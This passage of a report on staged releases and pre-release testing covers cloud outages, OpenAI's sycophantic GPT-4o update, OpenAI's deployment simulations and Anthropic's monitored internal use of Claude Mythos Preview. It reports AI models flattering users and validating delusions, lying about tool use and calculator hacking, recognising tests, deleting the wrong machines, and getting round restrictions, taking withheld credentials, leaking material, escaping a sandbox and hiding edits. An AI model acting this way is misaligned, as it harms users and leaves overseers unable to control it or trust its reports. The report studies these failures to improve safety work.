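Running CrowdStrike's content through the stages it skipped would have been enough to catch the fault. Google's code did go through its stages, and it had handled two weeks of worldwide traffic without this failure before the blank policy changed the conditions. A longer run under the earlier conditions would not have caught the fault, and the rule of three would not have been a guide to the risk. Hochstein compares such a fault to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout.

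Testers can trigger some of these hidden faults on purpose. Nadgowda and colleagues describe a change to how a ranking service at Meta handled requests that took too long. The change passed its tests because ordinary traffic rarely reached the faulty code. When engineers later replayed recorded requests, the different timing triggered the fault repeatedly, and machines began to crash. Meta now sends much of its replayed traffic to separate copies of its ranking services. In 90 days, these copies had more than 200,000 abnormal shutdowns without directly affecting the machines that serve users.

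Replaying recorded traffic would probably not have helped Google, because none of that traffic involved the new kind of policy. Google also warns in its guidance that artificial traffic can be dangerous in some systems. For example, a test of a billing system might charge real customers.

A fault can also occur just after engineers have finished looking for it. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain two outages in October 2025 at the service of that name, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications. New customer settings went through several stages with health checks, but the whole process was meant to finish within 5 to 10 minutes. On 9 October the system blocked some faulty settings at an early stage. Engineers then bypassed the block during a manual clean-up, and the settings disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa.

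On 29 October, other faulty settings passed every health check because the crash happened only later, when servers cleared old settings from memory. By then the faulty settings had spread worldwide and entered the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for rollbacks. Reloading the crashed process took about four and a half hours.

These cases call for different remedies:

| Change | Did it go through stages? | Did the fault appear during them? | The company's main remedies |
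|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike content, July 2024 | No | – | Release content in stages and test every piece in the sensor |
| Google Cloud code, May 2025 | Yes | No, nothing triggered it | Put new features behind flags and handle errors without crashing |
| Google Cloud policy, June 2025 | No | – | Spread policy data gradually |
| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Yes, until engineers bypassed them | Yes | Prevent anyone from bypassing the checks |
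| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Yes | No, it appeared afterwards | Make servers finish processing before they report success, and lengthen the stages |

Most of these remedies slow the company down. Customer settings on Azure Front Door took about 45 minutes to spread after the outages, though Microsoft hoped to shorten this once it had added further safeguards. While security content is being staged, some customers lack protection against new attacks. Hochstein also wonders whether spreading Google's policy data gradually will cause a future outage, since regions would temporarily have different rules.

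### Which faults canaries find

Canary releases work best on faults that are frequent, appear quickly, affect something engineers already measure, and do damage that a rollback can undo. Many faults in online services meet all four conditions. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems on Azure occur within an hour of an update. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users, according to Chamley, a solutions architect at Google Cloud.

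Other methods have to deal with the remaining three-quarters of Waze's incidents. Canaries are poor at finding rare faults, such as those in Adams's data that each user would meet once in thousands of years. They also miss faults that only a later change triggers, unless that change gets its own canary. Rolling back an update doesn't undo any permanent harm it has already caused.

Harm that no metric records may be the hardest for AI developers to catch. In spring 2026 three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, worse. One was an instruction to give shorter answers, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew four days later because, combined with other changes to the instructions, it had reduced code quality. The three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic had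 begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. User preferences don't necessarily reveal such harm, because users may prefer the worse version, as OpenAI found in A/B tests of a chatbot update in April 2025.

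## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In late April OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or at risk. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

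The update had done well in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, much as a canary release does. The users liked being flattered, so the fault showed up in the results as an improvement.

### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into a single candidate. In the last phase of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

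The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model further in that direction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as training a system to please the customer immediately instead of asking whether it is helping. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but those tests could not show their combined effect.

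### Four checks before release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

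| Check | What it covered | Result for the update | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidates | They looked mainly for users who meant harm |
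| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers found it slightly off | OpenAI gave the numbers more weight |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it | Approval counted flattery as success |

OpenAI had less excuse for the missing evaluation than the table suggests. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had a written requirement with no test for it, the kind of gap that tracing is meant to expose in flight software. Even with a test, OpenAI might still have released the update, because it used its existing measurements of false statements and deception mostly to track progress.

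The two accounts of the expert testing differ. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was quite specific. Either way, the measurements were favourable, so OpenAI would have had to hold back the update on the testers' judgement alone, and it chose to release it. The programmer Simon Willison considers that decision the biggest mistake (Willison, 2025).

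A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that the update was good. If 55% of users preferred the new version when they saw both answers side by side, the result would be about three standard deviations from an even split in 1,000 comparisons, and more than 30 in 100,000. The figures for daily use had the same weakness, because a user who returns for praise raises them as much as one who returns for useful help.

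### Release, complaints and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and had released it to every user by Friday 25 April. It then monitored early use for two days. In a staged release, this monitoring would normally have happened before the update reached every user.

Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, it gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

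By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

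The full release revealed in a weekend the sycophancy that the A/B test had missed, probably because OpenAI was now paying attention to individual users' public posts. An A/B test averages the reactions of everyone in it, so a strong objection from a minority hardly shows. After the release, the most vocal users could post their worst examples where others would see and repeat them. They also knew that something had changed, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced on Friday that the update improved the model's personality.

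A slower rollout might therefore have helped a little. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a stage with 5% of them would have included about 25 million people, enough to produce many public complaints. But OpenAI would have had to give those complaints more weight than good ratings, which it had not done with its own testers' doubts.

### Which remedy would have worked

In its longer report, OpenAI promised to improve all of the checks that failed. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models early and comment on them, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

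A pre-release test would very likely have caught this fault, and later results suggest that such a test can reflect real use reasonably well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of realistic conversations, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's score of 0.145. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of models. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so the offline result alone would have been weaker evidence.

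A better measure during the A/B test would also have caught the sycophancy, with little grading. If 5% of the old version's answers were sycophantic and 10% of the new version's, a grader who read 500 answers from each would expect to find 25 and 50, a gap of about three standard deviations. The results would need to be broken down by subject, because the rate of sycophancy varies. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports finding it in 9% of conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

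Both remedies work only if someone has already identified the fault. Replaying recorded conversations before release, as OpenAI later did in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, makes the test more realistic, but graders can still catch only the faults they recognise. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method meant to find faults no one has identified yet. AI models search past conversations for users whose mood worsens and look for anything the chatbot did to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec. The method would be less suited to the April update, because flattery may well improve a user's mood while doing harm.

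The testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had before release, and it had no sycophancy score to check it against. This is a good argument for giving such warnings more authority. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless, and cancelling a release over any doubt could block many good ones. A more modest rule would be to delay the release until someone has tested for the suspected problem. In April 2025 that might have meant grading a few hundred answers for flattery, a small effort compared with an emergency rollback.

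OpenAI's first report proposed a different correction, collecting feedback in a way that gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with users who tire of flattery, but less with those who come to depend on it, because they may stay satisfied for months.

Judging models by user approval can also make a safer model look worse. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

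### Measuring harm in later A/B tests

OpenAI has since begun checking its A/B tests for harmful answers as well as user approval. The published results cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). Neither the GPT-5.1 card of November 2025 nor the GPT-5.3 Instant card of March 2026 gives a figure for sycophancy, so they don't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

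The new measurements have not settled every release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Thinking model did slightly worse than its predecessor on offline tests of emotional reliance but better in the A/B test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports worse offline results for self-harm than its predecessor's, but no observed increase in undesirable answers in real use. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity, a promise it repeated two months later in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

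Some disagreement is expected because the offline tests use conversations close to the worst case, while the A/B tests sample ordinary traffic. The A/B results also have what OpenAI acknowledges are "wide error bars", because the harmful answers are extremely rare and the tests are fairly small. Failing to observe an increase is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. For GPT-5.3, OpenAI had also added simulated conversations that develop in response to the model's answers, which may reveal problems that appear only in long exchanges.

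### The version OpenAI restored

The sycophancy was easy to find once everyone had the update, because it was frequent and a reader could often recognise it in a single answer. OpenAI could remove it by restoring an earlier model. Users who had acted on bad advice could not always undo the consequences, but most of the flattery was probably just irritating.

A less obvious form of the same fault lasted much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing each new version with the one before it doesn't reveal a fault that both share, so a poor update could look acceptable next to GG. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt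 of the model it kept, but notes that such changes have less effect than further training.

Altman and other executives had received a warning in March, when they began getting strange emails from users who said ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The cases don't show how many of these crises the chatbot caused, or how many involved GG.

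A small A/B test would have been unlikely to detect harm of this kind. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If a new version raised that rate by a quarter, the test group would have about 18 more such people than an equally large control group, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 12. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would affect 140,000 people.

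## Replaying real conversations before release: OpenAI's GPT-5 series

An A/B test has to expose some users to a new model. Deployment simulation avoids this by replaying recorded conversations. OpenAI piloted the method in March 2026 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the forecasts with the model's behaviour in real use. Nobody seems to have published a closer comparison between a language model's pre-release test results and its behaviour after release.

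### The five steps

1. Sample recorded conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Generate a new answer. The candidate model reads the conversation and writes the next reply, which no user ever sees.
3. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit searches the replies for faults that nobody has been tracking.
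4. Forecast the rates. For each known fault, and any new one from the audit, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, which is another model that labels the replies. If it flags 50 replies in 200,000, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. Check the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers. The researchers ask whether any important fault was missing from their list, whether each known fault became more or less common as predicted, and how close the rates were.

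The last step is unusual. Conventional safety tests score a model on difficult prompts, and that score doesn't correspond to any rate in real use, so nothing that happens after release can show that it was wrong.

The method regenerates only one answer per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier answers, and the user never reacts to the new one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

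### How the researchers tested the forecasts

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the others involved deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

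The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first was to use OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relies on these prompts for its system cards and launch decisions, but these prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

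The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, about six weeks after release. Nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results. However, OpenAI didn't have these new forecasts when it decided to release the model. For harassment, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had estimated that 99.9534% of answers would be free of violations, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. The later forecast was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4, so the improved simulation seems to have made the harassment forecast worse.

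### What the simulation predicted well

The simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In the categories that the challenging prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

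Thirteen cases are not many, and only four involved GPT-5.4. The simulation was correct in all four, and the challenging prompts were correct in two. The simulation's lead shrinks when smaller changes are included. It was then correct in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts were correct in 16.

The challenging prompts did poorly partly because they consist of old failures. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no violations from either the old model or the new one and so showed no change, although the real rates rose or fell by factors of 2.5 to 18. For non-violent crime, the prompts gave an estimate that GPT-5.4 would help in 0.7 answers per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4. OpenAI designed these prompts to stress-test models rather than to estimate rates, so the comparison doesn't show that they are bad stress tests.

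The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates (20 categories in each of three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

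### No better overall than assuming no change

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are always common and others always rare, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the results. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is no more impressive, because the median change in rates between the two models was a factor of about 1.5.

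The researchers had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not. Although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score, which measures how well a forecast fits the observed counts, was slightly worse. The selection below shows cases per 100,000 answers and includes the simulation's best and worst results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
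|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best at forecasting lies about tools. The rate of these lies more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly without exposing users to any of them. For fabricated facts, it predicted that the rate would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth.

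The simulation's usefulness depends on how often fault rates change substantially. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate changed less, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. A developer cares most about large changes but doesn't know before release which categories will have them, so a forecast of a large increase could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

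The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. One mistake had understated GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. The other had weakened the forecasts from challenging prompts. The simulation still beat those forecasts in six of nine categories, but the researchers say this result should no longer count as confirming their hypothesis.

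### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a ChatGPT model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. A user may then believe that the answer rests on sources the model never consulted. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers intended. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour the researchers measured in the series.

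For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because in 200,000 conversations the forecast corresponds to three or four cases and the real rate to about 70.

A small first stage of a release could have caught this increase. Among 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, about 35 would have contained calculator hacking, compared with 11 at the old rate. That gap is about seven standard deviations, so a developer running the same grader would have noticed it quickly. The developer would have needed to know about calculator hacking already, as OpenAI did by then.

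The method's ability to find a fault that nobody knows about is less certain. The researchers ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the real release. They did this after the real release, when they already knew about the behaviour, although OpenAI's announcement in places describes the method as having found it beforehand. The behaviour was also fairly common. The researchers call the result "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity.

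GPT-5.4 didn't provide a second test, because an audit of its real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that any new kind with a rate of at least 0.003% would almost certainly have appeared ten or more times in their 700,000 conversations. Their conclusion that no such kind existed also assumes that the audit never misses misbehaviour that appears ten times. Even if it never does, a new kind with a rate just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers.

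OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption, at least for coding agents. OpenAI took serious examples of misbehaviour that its monitor could already recognise and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to simulate a new kind of misbehaviour. The monitor still flagged 95% of the examples as at least moderately serious, but it put fewer than half of them in the higher severity class that human reviewers mainly read.

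### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of recorded conversations, one from GPT-5.2's users and one from GPT-5.4's users.

When GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own users in the simulator, the conversations already match its real use, so apart from chance, any difference between its simulated and real rates must come from the simulation. When it answers both sets of messages in the same simulator, any difference between the two results must come from the conversations.

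Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation was off mainly because the software they used to generate answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this difference. This is encouraging because engineers can correct their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

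Rates of misbehaviour in the conversations often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide. Canary releases avoid the effect of this variation by running both versions at once.

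OpenAI later adopted a similar remedy. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates. If the simulator misses half of all cases for both models, the ratio between their rates will still be right. The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, as from GPT-5.5. It also produced no calculator hacking.

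When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These errors measure only how realistic the simulation is. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them. The method's main advantage over ordinary tests is its record of past accuracy, and each major change to the simulation partly resets that record.

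### Whether the model can recognise the simulation

Replaying real conversations may avoid another weakness of ordinary safety tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results.

The researchers measured this awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also had monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One monitor looked for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee it. The June 2026 version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these rates:

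| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

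The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests in every conventional test set, including two that OpenAI keeps private. The private sets were as easy to recognise as the public ones, so the model can't simply have remembered the tests from training. It mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

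The detector labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because evaluation awareness can undermine conventional certification.

This evidence may not carry over fully to forecasts. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations recorded from its own use, whereas in a forecast the new model continues answers written by an older one and might become suspicious if it noticed the difference in style. The monitors also detect suspicion only if the model writes it down. The match may not hold for later models either, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of that model's simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

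### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each a request to another program to read a file, run a command or contact a server. By the time researchers replay the task, the files and servers have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would defeat the purpose of the test, because the model could delete data or leak secrets.

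OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also invented the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command could get the same response, including any temporary failure;
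- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely;
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their responses from other tasks;
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose it half the time. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four. The result depends on the judge, however. When OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.6 Sol and used that stronger model as the judge, it chose the simulated version only 42% of the time.

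OpenAI has since checked one of these forecasts against real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI's staff used the model, monitoring showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, which may have wiped unsaved work.

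This was a partial success for both approaches. The results of the simulation and the monitored internal deployment agreed, and both provided warning before the public release. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast partly relied on internal use. OpenAI judged the absolute rates low, released the model, and advised users to supervise its work on long coding tasks.

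### Audits with public conversations

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own models, so an outside examiner can't normally repeat the forecasts. The researchers tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations.

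Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, a little better than chance. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although chance could explain that difference.

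An independent certifier could use this kind of test to spot large problems, but not to verify a developer's claim that a fault had become 30% less common. WildChat might also work worse for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with OpenAI's. For coding agents, the researchers have not yet tested any public substitute.

### What old conversations cannot show

Deployment simulation replays conversations from an earlier deployment, so it can't be used for the first model in a new kind of product. The developer of such a model has to rely on conventional tests and a cautious release. Even for later models, the conversations reflect what people thought was worth asking the old model. If a new model can run a project for a week without help, few users will have asked its predecessor to do so. The researchers warn that their results don't show that the method would still work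 after a sudden jump in what models can do.

People may also start using a model differently even if its abilities stay the same. A new connection to outside software, a major news event or the start of a school term can bring conversations unlike those in the sample. The sample also has gaps from the start. For the ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning serious misuse has an obvious reason to opt out. OpenAI also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

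OpenAI also says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The dangerous answer imagined earlier, which occurs once in 10 million conversations, is far rarer than that. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias this introduces, an approach related to forecasting from the largest observed values. But replaying can't reveal a failure that nothing in the old conversations would trigger.

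OpenAI therefore describes the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests for severe risks. It could also work alongside a staged release. The first users of a more capable model would soon produce conversations of the new kind, which the developer could replay to test a repaired version before releasing it more widely.

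## Claude Mythos Preview: a one-day check, then monitored internal use

Monitoring of OpenAI's own staff gave early warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had relied on similar monitoring for Claude Mythos Preview a few months earlier. For the first time, it also tested a model before most staff could use it. A team spent 24 hours on the tests and recommended going ahead. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents from internal use and said the 24-hour check had not caught the most concerning behaviour.

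### The 24-hour check

Anthropic used to give staff a new model as soon as its results during training looked good enough. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company changed this practice because the model had improved so much during training that Anthropic worried about the damage a misaligned version could do from inside the company's systems.

For 24 hours only a small testing group had access, and Anthropic kept the model out of Claude Code and other tools that would let it act as an agent. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The main ones were:

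- a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, with a second version in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness;
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was sandbagging, and how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down;
- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, with monitoring software checking what the new model did;
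- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training;
- red-teaming by security specialists, who looked for any willingness to steal the model's weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. However, it was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. The team still recommended internal deployment, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got access on 24 February 2026.

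### What internal use revealed

In most of the serious incidents, the model met an obstacle in a difficult task and acted recklessly to get past it. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every other user's similar jobs too, despite warnings. It posted internal technical material on a public website, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. In several cases it obtained passwords or access keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases it hid what it had done, for example by keeping unauthorised edits out of a project's change history.

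One incident on Anthropic's list came from a test. A simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computer, and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Staff use therefore did not reveal every incident, although Anthropic writes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only through monitored internal use.

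Anthropic's monitoring software checks records of internal use after the event. It gives rates per completion (a single model output), and one long task can contain many completions. The third column below applies the rule of three to those rates, under its usual assumptions.

| Behaviour | Reported frequency | Completions needed for a 95% chance of one case | Seen in the final version? |
|---|---|---|---|
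| Getting round a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% | Over 30,000 | Yes, less often |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% | Over 30,000 | Not reported separately |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting security flaws in test software and then "finding" them | Below 0.0002% | Over 1.5 million | No clear case |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Below 0.0002% | Over 1.5 million | Yes |
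| Trying to manipulate an AI judge into accepting its work | Fewer than ten cases | – | None detected |

A canary comparison of error rates would probably have favoured the new model, which misbehaved less often than its predecessor but could do more damage each time. Every version that Anthropic used seemed to pose less risk than Opus 4.6 on every assessment of the model's tendencies. The danger came from the model's greater ability, and from staff who gave it wider access and checked on it less often. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs.

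### Why one day was not enough

The behaviour that most worried Anthropic occurred in long sessions on computers connected to a network. Such sessions were hard for the automated auditor to imitate convincingly. The worst acts were also very rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so even 100,000 perfectly realistic test sessions would have had at most a 10% chance of including one.

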